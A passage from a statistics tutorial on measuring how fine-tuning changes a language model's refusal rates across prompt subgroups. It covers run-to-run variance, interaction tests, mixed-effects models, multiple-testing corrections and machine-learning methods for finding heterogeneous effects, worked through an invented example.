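*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends a weaker form of pairing, in which both methods use the same seeds. This takes no extra work but may not help much. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the new model's refusals on individual prompts resembled the original's only slightly more than those of a model with a different seed did. Short fine-tuning runs with the same seed may diverge less.

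### If there is only one run

A company that can do only one training run should restrict its claim to the two models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports this limitation well. It covers 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset with one run each, and states that its intervals do not include the full variation between fine-tuning runs. The company could report that refusals rose 6 points more on medicine than on coding in its new model, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and that it has not tested whether another run would give the same gap.

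A study that also discusses the method can use a τ estimated from repeated runs of a smaller model and disclose this. With one pair of runs, a τ of 1.5 points gives a standard error of 4.0, while a τ of 6 points gives 7.1. Reporting both shows how much the standard error depends on the borrowed value. Knopov and Shvai found that studies were less likely to have too few runs when they were planned with an upper confidence bound on the pilot variance instead of the estimate itself. For three pilot runs, an 80% upper bound on τ is about twice the estimate.

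Small models may vary more between training runs than large ones. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation of coding accuracy across three seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 for one with 32 billion. A τ borrowed from a smaller model would then be cautious for a larger one, but this is not guaranteed, because the PolyPythias outliers occurred only at the largest size. The borrowed τ also has to be for the same behaviour. In the same 32-billion-parameter runs, rates of particular kinds of failure varied by 1.3 to 3.3 points, so a τ borrowed from accuracy would have been much too small for them.

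Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, takes less compute than repeating the training run, but it is a less direct guide to how much runs vary. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models for *Signal and Noise*, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more across runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). The company could therefore compare checkpoint fluctuations in medicine and coding to judge which is likely to have the larger run deviation. It should not use the size of the fluctuation as τ, because a high correlation does not mean that the two are equal in size, and all the checkpoints of one run may share the same deviation.

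## Testing subgroups named in advance

The company chose medicine and coding as its subgroups before it collected any data, so it has one comparison to test. The commonest mistake is to test each group separately and compare the verdicts. With standard errors clustered by template, the results are:

| | Estimate | Standard error | z | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on medicine prompts | 9 points | 2.6 points | 3.4 | 0.0006 |
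| Effect on coding prompts | 3 points | 2.6 points | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Difference between the effects | 6 points | 3.7 points | 1.6 | 0.11 |

The fine-tuning could have raised refusals by the same amount on medicine and coding prompts, even though only the medicine effect is significant. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 14 points for medicine and from −2 to 8 for coding, so both effects could easily be 6 points.

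Concluding that two groups differ because only one has a significant result often produces false findings. If the true effect were 6 points in both groups, each would have a 63% chance of a significant result, and exactly one would be significant 47% of the time.

Checking whether the two intervals overlap has the opposite problem, because it can miss a significant difference. If both effects have the same standard error, the intervals stop overlapping only when the effects are 3.9 standard errors apart (10.3 points here), but a difference of 2.8 standard errors (7.3 points) is already significant.

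### Interaction tests

An interaction test avoids both mistakes by testing the difference itself, as in the last row of the table:

z = (medicine effect − coding effect) / √( SE² for medicine + SE² for coding )

The variances add because the two groups have no templates in common.

Testing each subgroup separately sometimes leads to the right conclusion about whether the effects differ. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate moral dilemmas alone and after a discussion among two or three copies of the same model. Discussion made the models more likely to approve of harming one person to help many in "personal" dilemmas, where the harm is direct. The effect was 0.59 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.05. In "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, the change was not significant. If its standard error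 was also about 0.05, the change was at most 0.10, so the two effects differ by at least 0.49, or about seven standard errors. The interaction term in their regression model tests this difference directly, so it is the figure to cite.

With more than two subgroups, a joint test checks whether all the effects could be equal:

Q = sum over subgroups of (subgroup effect − average effect)² / SE²

The average gives more weight to more precise estimates. If the effects are equal, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of subgroups minus one. With two subgroups, Q is the square of the interaction test's z.

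Suppose the company adds four topics with 120 templates each and finds effects of 11.5 points for chemistry, 7 for law, 5 for finance and 0.5 for travel. The average over the six topics is still 6 points. Q is 11.8 with 5 degrees of freedom, and P is 0.04. This is some evidence that the effect depends on the topic, but the test does not identify which topics differ.

To test for heterogeneity alone, a joint test should compare the full regression model with one that leaves out only the interaction between intervention and subgroup. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compares the accuracy of two language models' judgements under several experimental conditions. Its main test leaves out both the effect of condition and the interaction between condition and judge, so a significant result shows that the condition matters for at least one judge, but not that it matters more for one than for the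 other. The equivalent test for medicine and coding has a P value of 0.001 because the fine-tuning clearly raised refusals in at least one of the two subjects.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can handle pairing and clustering together. It works with the scores themselves instead of the paired differences, and it starts with the averages:

score = β₀ + β₁ × new + β₂ × medicine + β₃ × new × medicine + noise

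Here "new" is 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original, and "medicine" is 1 for medicine prompts and 0 for coding prompts. In the invented example, the refusal rate rose after fine-tuning from 10% to 13% on coding prompts and from 30% to 39% on medicine prompts. In percentage points, β₀ is therefore 10, β₁ is 3, β₂ is 20 and the interaction, β₃, is 6.

Next, the analyst adds a random intercept for each template, which gives each template its own baseline refusal rate. "Random" means that the analyst treats the templates as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much their baselines vary, usually assuming a normal distribution. A second random intercept, for each prompt, accounts for the pairing.

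A random slope lets the effect of the fine-tuning vary by template too. One template's effect might be 20 points above the average for its topic and another's 10 points below. The analyst again estimates the spread of these deviations. In the balanced invented example, the model with random slopes gives the same standard error for the gap as clustering, 3.7 points.

For scores of 0 or 1, researchers usually fit the model on the log-odds scale. On that scale β₃ is about 0.10, because the fine-tuning multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.49 for medicine and 1.34 for coding. Testing β₃ therefore tests whether those two multipliers differ, not the gap of 6 percentage points. To estimate that gap, the company has to convert the fitted model's predictions back into refusal rates and average them within each topic.

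### What goes wrong without random slopes

A model with random intercepts but no random slopes assumes that the fine-tuning has the same effect on every template in a topic. For the company's data, it gives the gap a standard error of 2.3 points, as if all the prompts were independent. If the true gap were zero, a test at the 5% level using this standard error would be significant about 22% of the time.

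Psychologists have known of the underlying problem for decades. *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised studies that tested a small set of words and drew conclusions about language in general without treating the words as a sample. *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) made the same case for stimuli such as photographs of faces, and recommended mixed-effects models in which both participants and stimuli are random. *Random Effects Structure for Confirmatory Hypothesis Testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) used simulations to show that random intercepts alone are not enough when the same items appear in every condition, and advised including every random slope that the design allows.

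Omitting random slopes may explain why two analyses in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gave such different P values. The study compares AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. For the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2, the P value was 0.046 in an analysis of each paper's paired difference and below 0.001 in a mixed-effects model. The study attributes the smaller P value to the mixed-effects model's greater power. But that model has only a random intercept for each paper, so it assumes that the gap between the reviewers is the same on every paper. The paired analysis does not assume this, so its P value is safer to rely on.

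The largest body of evidence on such slopes comes from trials with human participants. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, reanalysed 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health. The outcomes were tests and questionnaires, with 5.8 million responses to single items. Their model gives each item its own treatment effect, and the standard error of the average effect becomes

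SE = √( SE² assuming a constant effect + (SD of item effects)² / number of items )

In the most extreme dataset, this was more than four times the standard error that assumed a constant effect. Recruiting more participants reduces only the first term. For the company, repeated responses play the same role as extra participants. No number of repeated responses or extra variants of each template could bring the standard error of the gap below 3.3 points.

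Gilbert and colleagues consider random intercepts appropriate if the claim concerns only the items in the test. Likewise, the company could leave out the slopes if its claim concerns only its own templates.

The formula also gives a quick check on studies that report only an average effect. An effect stops being significant once the standard deviation of the item effects exceeds

√( number of items × [ (effect / 1.96)² − SE² ] )

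An effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 remains significant unless its standard deviation across items exceeds 0.52 with 20 items or 0.37 with 10, and some of the 75 datasets have variation that large. In their study of moral dilemmas, Keshmirian and colleagues included a random slope for repetition but none for group discussion, so their standard error assumes that discussion has the same effect on every dilemma. Even with only ten personal dilemmas, though, the effect of 0.59 would remain significant unless its standard deviation across dilemmas exceeded about 0.9.

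Random slopes can also be used to predict the effect on an untested item. The 95% prediction interval is the average effect plus or minus 1.96 × √( SE² + (SD of item effects)² ). In one of the trials, the interval for a depression treatment included harmful effects, so the treatment might make some symptoms worse even though it helps on average. In the invented example, template effects have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the interval for a new medicine template runs from about −41 to 59 points. The normal distribution is a rough approximation here, but the company cannot assume that refusals will rise by 9 points on any given kind of medicine request.

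A named subgroup can explain part of this variation. In an earlier analysis that Gilbert and colleagues cite, a common class of antidepressants had its largest effect on questionnaire items about mood. Separating these from items about physical symptoms accounted for about half the variation in item effects. The company could add an interaction for questions about doses, for example, and see how much the remaining variation falls.

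An effect that varies between questions can also look like one that varies between models. Suppose a new system prompt mainly helps with easy questions. Weak models get more of those wrong, so their total scores may rise more, even if the system prompt helps every model equally on any given question. Gilbert and colleagues show that total scores alone are not enough to distinguish this from a system prompt that really helps weak models more. Analysts can tell the two apart using results for each question, provided they let the system prompt's effect vary with both the question and the model.

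These models need a lot of data. Simulations that Gilbert and colleagues cite suggest at least 500 participants and 20 items. Complex models may also fail to converge, which means the software finds no stable solution. *Quality Without Usefulness* keeps its interaction term only when the model converges. An evaluation of heterogeneity needs that term, so if the mixed-effects model fails to converge, the evaluation can still use the interaction test on template averages.

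### Crossed random effects in language-model studies

When several models answer the same prompts, researchers can use a crossed mixed-effects model, with random effects for both prompts and models, instead of two-way clustering. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used one to study whether earlier answers in a conversation influence later ones. Twelve models judged 63 items, such as code samples and meals, either alone or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the probability of "no" by about 5 percentage points on average. Because the outcome is already a difference between conditions, a random intercept for each item lets the effect vary by item, as a random slope would in a model of the raw answers.

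Items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in these differences and models for 2.6%. Temkit used only the item share to calculate a design effect of 9.7, and concluded that the 8,387 differences were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. This is reasonable for a claim about these 12 models. For a claim about language models in general, the model share matters more, because each model contributes about 700 differences and each item only 133. Including both shares raises the design effect to about 28, which makes the data equivalent to about 300 independent differences.

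Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend mixed-effects models for benchmarks more generally, partly because these models separate the sources of variance and estimate each question's difficulty. NIST, which published the work, applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But the reviewer study shows that a smaller standard error is an improvement only if the statistical model includes the variation relevant to the claim.

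### Partial pooling

The company could estimate each topic's effect from that topic's data alone, or use the overall average for every topic. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, and mixed-effects models do it automatically for random effects. It uses the same shrinkage as the earlier estimates for single prompts:

pooled estimate = average effect + w × (topic's own estimate − average effect)

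w = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + SE²)

The six topic estimates have a variance of 16.1, of which sampling error accounts for 6.8. The remaining 9.3 is the variance of the true effects, which gives them a standard deviation of about 3 points, so w is 9/(9 + 6.8), or 0.57.

| Topic | Own estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 11.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Medicine | 9.0 points | 7.7 points |
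| Law | 7.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Finance | 5.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Coding | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Travel | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |

Pooling reduces the typical error from 2.6 to about 2.0 points if the average and spread of the true effects are known. It helps most with the highest and lowest estimates. The highest estimate is probably high partly by luck, so a company that reports 11.5 points for chemistry will usually find a smaller effect in a second evaluation. With only medicine and coding, the company could learn almost nothing about the spread from the data and would have to assume a value.

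This gain is an average over all the topics, and pooling can make the estimate for a small, unusual subgroup much worse. Suppose the company adds prompts about self-harm but writes only 10 templates, so the standard error is about 9 points. The true effect and the subgroup's own estimate are both 25 points. The weight w is 0.10, so the pooled estimate is 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 13. The whole interval is far below the true effect.

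The calculation treats self-harm as a typical topic that happened to get a high estimate. If the company has reason to expect a different effect for self-harm, it should leave that topic out of the pool and write more templates for it. Either way, it should publish the unpooled estimates, since users who ask about self-harm gain nothing from better estimates for law and finance.

### Correcting for many tests

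Testing many subgroups can produce false positives even if the subgroups were named in advance. If no real differences exist, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one P value below 0.05.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, however the tests are related. The analyst sorts the m P values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The analyst compares the P value in position k with 0.05 × k/m, then reports the last result that meets its threshold and all those before it as findings. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

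Suppose the company tests whether the effect depends on each of ten prompt features, such as length or language, and the remaining five P values are all above 0.14.

| Position | P value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

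One finding passes Holm's method and four pass Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm suits a short list of claims that the company will publish or act on. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening, when the company will retest the findings on new prompts. It is also easier to abuse, because adding ten tests that were certain to succeed would raise the limit for the smallest P value in the table from 0.005 to 0.0275.

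The company therefore has to decide in advance which tests to correct together. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, makes this decision part of designing the experiment. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, applies Benjamini-Hochberg to a stated list of primary tests, including one interaction, and reports uncorrected P values for the rest, which it labels exploratory. If the company's only primary test compares medicine with coding, that test needs no correction. It would need one if the company had picked that comparison from the 15 possible pairs of six topics after seeing the results.

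### Software for these corrections

Two Python packages from 2026 automate much of this work. One, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), compares every pair of models and applies the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all the comparisons, including any the user does not plan to report. Chandrahas checked both corrections against statsmodels, an established statistics library, and the permutation test against a full enumeration of small cases. The check on bootstrap intervals used only 200 simulated datasets. With so few, measured coverage would typically vary by 1.5 percentage points even for a perfect method, so this check would catch only large errors.

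As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The published accuracies imply uncorrected P values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for these three, so Benjamini-Hochberg would have found all 36 differences significant. Results for single questions were not public, so the analysis could not pair the models' answers by question, which would probably have made the gaps clearer. Accounting for clustering by subject could make them less clear.

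The second package, evalstats, chooses its methods based on simulations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared eleven approaches to multiple testing on simulated evaluations of 3 to 20 models or prompts, and on real benchmark results. The table gives the simulated results for four of these approaches. Power is the chance of showing that the best option differs from every other.

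| Method | Any false positive, pass/fail scores | Any false positive, continuous scores | Power, pass/fail scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 2.3% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 3.1% | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 4.0% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 3.5% | 26.0% | 45.5% |

Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using the fact that some combinations of equalities are impossible: if A and B differ, C cannot equal both. Romano-Wolf resamples the data to account for correlations between the comparisons. By default, evalstats uses Romano-Wolf with 30 or more items and Shaffer with fewer, but either gains only about one percentage point of power over Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg gains more, but it allows more false findings when some differences are real. Its false positive rate looks just as safe in the table because Arawjo measured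 false positives where no true differences existed, and there the false discovery rate is the same as the chance of any false finding.

evalci reports a bootstrap interval with every paired comparison, while Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. In simulations of paired pass/fail scores that deliberately included very lopsided results, the basic bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On real benchmark data, they contained it 83% of the time with 15 items and about 95% with 100.

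Neither package's standard comparison tests for an interaction. evalci can compare the two versions separately within medicine and within coding, which gives the two P values from the start of this section. evalstats can cross version with topic, but it then compares the four combinations in pairs, and none of the six comparisons measures the difference between the two effects. The company should instead compare the 120 template averages for medicine with the 120 for coding, as two independent groups. evalci has a test for independent groups, but Arawjo has not yet validated evalstats' intervals for such groups.

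## Finding the most affected prompts with machine learning

The company compared medicine with coding because it expected them to differ. But the fine-tuning may have had its largest effect on prompts nobody thought to compare, such as questions about doses for children. Economists who run field experiments have the same problem. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 randomised trials from leading economics journals and found that 40% reported effects for subgroups. Picking subgroups after seeing the results produces false findings, but testing only those chosen in advance ignores most of what researchers record about their participants.

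They solve this by having a machine-learning model search one part of the data for subgroups and then testing its findings on the rest. This takes more data than testing a subgroup named in advance. An earlier version, *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017), gives a numerical example in which the search reduced statistical power about as much as discarding half the sample. If a particular subgroup matters to the company, it should still name that subgroup in advance.

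### Predicting paired differences

In an ordinary trial, nobody observes the effect on any one person, so there are no examples of individual effects to train a model on. Researchers can construct a substitute for each person's effect. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, they multiply each treated person's outcome by 2 and each untreated person's outcome by −2. Among people with the same characteristics, these values average out to the conditional effect, but each value is very noisy.

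The company ran both versions on every prompt, so it can train an ordinary prediction model on the paired differences. For a prompt with features x, the paired difference is

d = s(x) + noise

where s(x) is the conditional effect and the noise averages zero among prompts with the same features. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that their method works with any unbiased signal of this kind. For the medicine prompts, with one response from each version, the paired difference has a variance of 0.28, compared with about 1.4 for the substitute. The paired difference takes two responses instead of one, but the company still reaches the same precision with less than half as many responses. The next section covers prompts for which one of the two responses is missing.

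The features can be labels, such as topic, language and length, or an embedding of the whole prompt. As with named subgroups, they must describe the prompt, not the response.

### Subgroups that exist only in the training data

A flexible model fits noise as well as real effects, so we can't tell from its training data whether the subgroups it finds are real. Suppose fine-tuning raises refusals by 6 points on every prompt. The company has 240 templates, and noise alone gives the template averages a standard deviation of 18 points. The company fits a linear regression with 60 prompt features. By chance, the regression will explain about 60/239, or a quarter, of the variance, so its predictions will have a standard deviation of about 9 points.

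If the company sorts the same templates by these predictions, the top fifth will show an average effect of about 19 points and the bottom fifth about −7. The predictions will also look highly significant, with a t statistic of about 9. On new templates, the average effect would be 6 points in both fifths.

Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated this with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on data in which the treatment had no effect on anyone. The forest predicted effects far from zero for the groups it ranked as most and least affected, but the average effects estimated for the same groups in held-out data were much closer to zero. They also mention real trials, without giving details, in which an ordinary subgroup analysis found differences that their method did not.

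### The procedure

For the company's data, the method has six steps.

1. Divide the templates at random into two halves, keeping all the variants of a template together.
2. On the first half, train any model to predict the paired difference from the prompt's features. Call its prediction S(x).
3. On the second half, regress the paired differences on S(x) and test whether the slope is zero, using standard errors clustered by template.
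4. Sort the templates in the second half into five equal groups by S(x), and average the paired differences in each group.
5. Compare the features of the prompts in the top and bottom groups.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with new random halves, perhaps 100 times, and combine the results.

The regression in step 3 estimates the best linear predictor of the effect. The averages in step 4 are the sorted group average treatment effects (GATES), and the comparison in step 5 is a classification analysis (CLAN).

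The company can try several kinds of model in step 2 and keep the one that predicts best within the first half. Chernozhukov and colleagues also allow analysts to choose the model by its performance on the second half, but that adds another search, so choosing within the first half is safer.

Splitting the data by single prompts instead of whole templates would undermine the test. In the invented example, the paired differences for two variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.4. The predictions of a model that had only memorised the average result for four variants of each template would therefore have a correlation of 0.54 with the results for the fifth variants. The model would look like a good predictor but be useless for new templates.

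Something similar happened when Chernozhukov and colleagues reanalysed a trial of microcredit in Morocco. The trial covered 5,551 households in 81 pairs of villages, and the model's features included a label for each pair. With an elastic net, a form of linear regression, those labels explained 94% to 98% of the variation in whether a household was in the most or the least affected fifth, while household characteristics explained only 16% to 35%. With a random forest, the labels explained 72% to 81% and household characteristics 8% to 28%. The effects may well differ between villages, but the pair labels can't be used to predict effects in villages outside the trial.

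### Why a poor predictor does not invalidate the test

Once the first half of the data has produced S(x), it is a fixed number for each prompt in the second half, just like the prompt's length. The slope that the regression estimates is therefore

slope = Cov(d, S) / Var(S) = Cov(s, S) / Var(S)

The two expressions are equal because the noise in d is unrelated to the prompt's features. If the effect is the same on every prompt, s is constant and its covariance with S is zero, so even a poor predictor does not create false differences. It only makes real ones harder to find. A significant slope shows that the effect varies and that S predicts some of the variation. If the slope is not significant, the effect may be constant, or S may have failed to capture how it varies.

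The slope also corrects the predictions. It is 1 for a perfect predictor but usually lower in practice, because flexible models tend to predict differences that are too large.

The original method has to work with one outcome per person, so its regression is more complicated:

Y = αB(x) + β₁(D − p) + β₂(D − p)(S − mean S) + error

Here D is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, p is the probability of treatment, and B(x) is a prediction of the outcome without treatment. The regression weights each person by 1/[p(1 − p)]. With both responses to every prompt, p is ½ and all the weights are equal. D − p is ½ for the new version and −½ for the old one, so subtracting the old version's equation from the new version's gives

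d = β₁ + β₂(S − mean S) + error

B(x) cancels, so the company does not have to predict baseline refusal rates. β₁ is the average effect and β₂ is the slope. The regression for the group effects simplifies in the same way, to the mean paired difference in each group.

### An example with five groups

The company's 240 templates are too few for this method. The second half would have 120 templates, or 24 in each group, so each group effect would have a standard error of about 6 points. Suppose the company enlarges its suite to 1,350 templates on many topics and again finds an average effect of 6 points. Each group now has 135 templates, and each group effect has a standard error of 2.5 points.

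| Group, sorted by S(x) | Mean prediction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6 points | 1 point |
| Second | 1 point | 3 points |
| Third | 6 points | 5 points |
| Fourth | 11 points | 8 points |
| Highest fifth | 18 points | 13 points |

The top and bottom groups differ by 12 points. The standard error of that difference is 2.5 × √2, or 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 19 points and the P value is 0.0007. The model predicted a difference of 24 points, twice as large. Fitting a line through the five groups gives a slope of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.14. If the model predicts an effect of 26 points for a new template, which is 20 above average, the corrected estimate is 6 + 0.50 × 20, or 16 points.

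The joint test from the previous section gives Q = 14.1 with 4 degrees of freedom and P = 0.007. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the top and bottom groups because the joint test does not use the order of the groups. Imai and Li (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, also test whether the effects rise from the lowest group to the highest. If the measured effects clearly failed to do so, the company would know that the model ranks prompts badly.

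The search gives a less precise estimate than a comparison of subgroups named in advance, because the company has to set some templates aside for training. If half of the 1,350 templates were about medicine and half about coding, the company could use all of them to estimate the gap between the two topics, with a standard error of only 1.6 points.

The last step is to describe the extreme groups.

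| Feature of the prompts | Highest fifth | Lowest fifth | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About medicine | 58% | 24% | 34 points | 6 points |
| Asks for a dose or quantity | 48% | 9% | 39 points | 5 points |
| Length | 34 words | 31 words | 3 words | 2 words |

Questions about quantities are much more common among the prompts that the model predicts to be most affected. This does not show that asking for a quantity causes the extra refusals, since such questions may also mention drugs that are more dangerous. If the company compares dozens of features, it should correct for the number of tests. The best follow-up is to write new templates with and without a request for a quantity, then test the quantity requests as a named subgroup. A later section covers searches in which a language model proposes the features in free text.

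Chernozhukov and colleagues used the method on a trial in Haryana, India, that combined small incentives, reminders and local ambassadors to persuade parents to vaccinate their children. On average, about 3 more children per village completed their vaccinations each month. The number rose by 12.3 in the most affected fifth of the data and fell by 8.0 in the least affected fifth. The slope was 1.09, so the predictions needed almost no correction. The most affected villages had lower vaccination rates before the trial, and the government already wanted to start with those villages.

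These results come from only 25 treated and 78 untreated villages. If each village goes entirely into one half of the data, a group in the test half has about ten villages, two or three of them treated. Clustered standard errors are unreliable with so few clusters. The fall of 8.0 is larger than the average of 6.6 vaccinated children per month in untreated villages, so it is possible only if the villages in that group would otherwise have vaccinated far more children than average. The difference between high and low groups may be real, but I would not rely on its size, or on the finding that the programme backfired, without a second trial.

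### One random split is not enough

A different random division of the templates would give a different S(x), different groups and a different P value. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and one analyst could try several random seeds and report the best result.

Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure many times and report medians, but they double the median P value. To see why this works, suppose the effect does not vary. Any one split then has a 2.5% chance of a P value below 0.025. The median is below 0.025 only if at least half of the splits have such a P value. If that happened in more than 5% of datasets, the average share of splits with such a P value would be more than 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is impossible. So the doubled median falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, even though the splits all reuse the same data. If the median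 P value in the invented example were 0.0007, the company would report 0.0014.

The 2017 version combines many 95% intervals into one by taking the median of their lower limits and the median of their upper limits. The combined interval's guaranteed coverage is only 90%.

The correction is usually too cautious because it allows for the worst possible dependence between splits. *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much too cautious it is in 10,000 simulated trials with 1,000 participants each. The false positive rates are for a treatment with no effect on anyone, tested at the 5% level.

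| Method | False positives, one split | False positives, 100 splits | Power, one split | Power, 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on two-thirds, test on one-third | 5.1% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Sequential | 4.7% | 0.03% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| Simple cross-fitting | 8.4% | 0.8% | 81.0% | 84.3% |

Cross-fitting divides the data into several folds and tests each one with a model trained on all the others, so every observation contributes to the test. The simple version then treats the results as independent, which produced too many false positives with a single split. The sequential method, which Stefan Wager proposed in a comment on the original paper, trains on the first fold and tests on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. A fold is never used for testing after it has been used for training, which keeps the false positive rate close to 5%.

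Simple cross-fitting with 100 splits looks best in the table, but Chernozhukov and colleagues do not expect this to hold in general. An effect of zero everywhere is unusually easy for a model to learn. The company's null hypothesis is harder to learn, because its average effect is clearly not zero and it wants to know whether the effect varies.

*Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"* (Imai and Li, 2025) averages each group's effect over the folds of a single cross-fit instead of repeating the random split. Its variance formula includes the uncertainty from dividing the data at random. With 1,350 templates, each group would contain 270 templates instead of 135. If the folds were nearly independent, this would cut the standard error from 2.5 to about 1.8 points.

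Imai and Li's method assumes that the effect does not jump at the boundaries between groups. They prove that the usual confidence interval can fail if there is a jump, because the bias from misplacing a boundary shrinks no faster than the standard error. They also assume that different prompts get different scores. A model that used only topic labels would violate both assumptions, since every medicine prompt would have the same score and a boundary could fall in the middle of the topic.

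The estimate from a single cross-fit still depends on the random seed. In the reply's simulations, the true difference between the top and bottom groups was zero. Keeping the largest estimate from five seeds made Imai and Li's method overestimate the difference by 0.14 on average, about one standard deviation of an estimate made without this selection. The median over 100 splits was off by only 0.03. Both methods were still conservative after the selection, with false positive rates of 1.7% and 0.01% respectively.

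*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) averages over many splits instead of taking medians, and proves a central limit theorem for the average. The theorem covers repeated cross-fitting, so an analyst can train on most of the data, test on all of it and still get reproducible results. It requires only that the trained model converges to some limit as the data grow, at any speed, even if that limit is wrong. The estimate describes the trained models, averaged together, rather than an ideal predictor. By contrast, Fava points out that the published median intervals need a condition that holds, for example, when the training part is large relative to the test part, and that Imai and Li's cross-fitting relies on assumptions about how fast the model converges.

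However, Fava shows that ordinary intervals based on the theorem can be too narrow when the model converges to a constant. This matters for the company because a good model will converge to a constant if the fine-tuning has the same effect on every prompt. Fava works out a correction for comparing the performance of two models and explains how the argument extends to other cases. In simulations and a reanalysis of an experiment on charitable giving, the new approach detected heterogeneity more often than earlier methods.

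For the company, medians over 100 splits are a sensible default. They require training a small prediction model 100 times but no new responses, and they leave little room for choosing a random seed that happens to give a favourable result. If the result is borderline, Fava's method may be worth the extra work.

More splits cannot show whether a subgroup is peculiar to the company's one training run. To check this, the company can fine-tune a second time, train S(x) on paired differences from the first run, and test it on other templates with the second run. A subgroup peculiar to the first run should not appear in the second.

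### Causal trees, forests and single prompts

A causal tree divides prompts into groups with a series of questions. It might first separate requests for a quantity from all others, and then separate those that mention a child. With paired data, this is essentially an ordinary regression tree that predicts the paired difference. An "honest" tree, which Athey and Imbens proposed in 2016, uses one part of the data to choose the questions and another to estimate the effect in each final group, or leaf. As with the sorted-group effects, the estimates are valid because the analyst fixes the groups before estimating their effects. The groups are easier to describe than fifths of a score. But the intervals are valid only for the chosen split of the data, and a different split can produce a very different tree.

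A causal forest averages many such trees to estimate an effect for each prompt. Wager and Athey derived confidence intervals for these estimates. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the theory requires a small, fixed number of features with a roughly uniform distribution. But an embedding has hundreds of features.

Similar prompts become scarce as the number of features grows. A 1982 result by Charles Stone implies that if the company knows only that the effect changes at a limited rate as the features change, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than N^(−1/(2 + k)) for N prompts and k features. Halving this error therefore takes at least 2^(2 + k) times as many prompts.

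| Number of features | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times as much |
| 5 | 128 times as much |
| 20 | 4 million times as much |

Real effects are often simpler than the worst case. If only a few features matter, a model may predict well even from a long embedding. But a confidence interval must also allow for bias in the predictions. Machine-learning methods reduce noise by introducing some bias, and Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that this bias is typically at least comparable to the sampling error. If the bias equals one standard error, a 95% interval that ignores this bias contains the true value only 83% of the time, and if it equals two, only 48%. We cannot determine the size of the bias from the data without further assumptions that nobody can check.

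The five-group analysis avoids this problem because it estimates only averages over many prompts, so S(x) does not have to be accurate for any single prompt.

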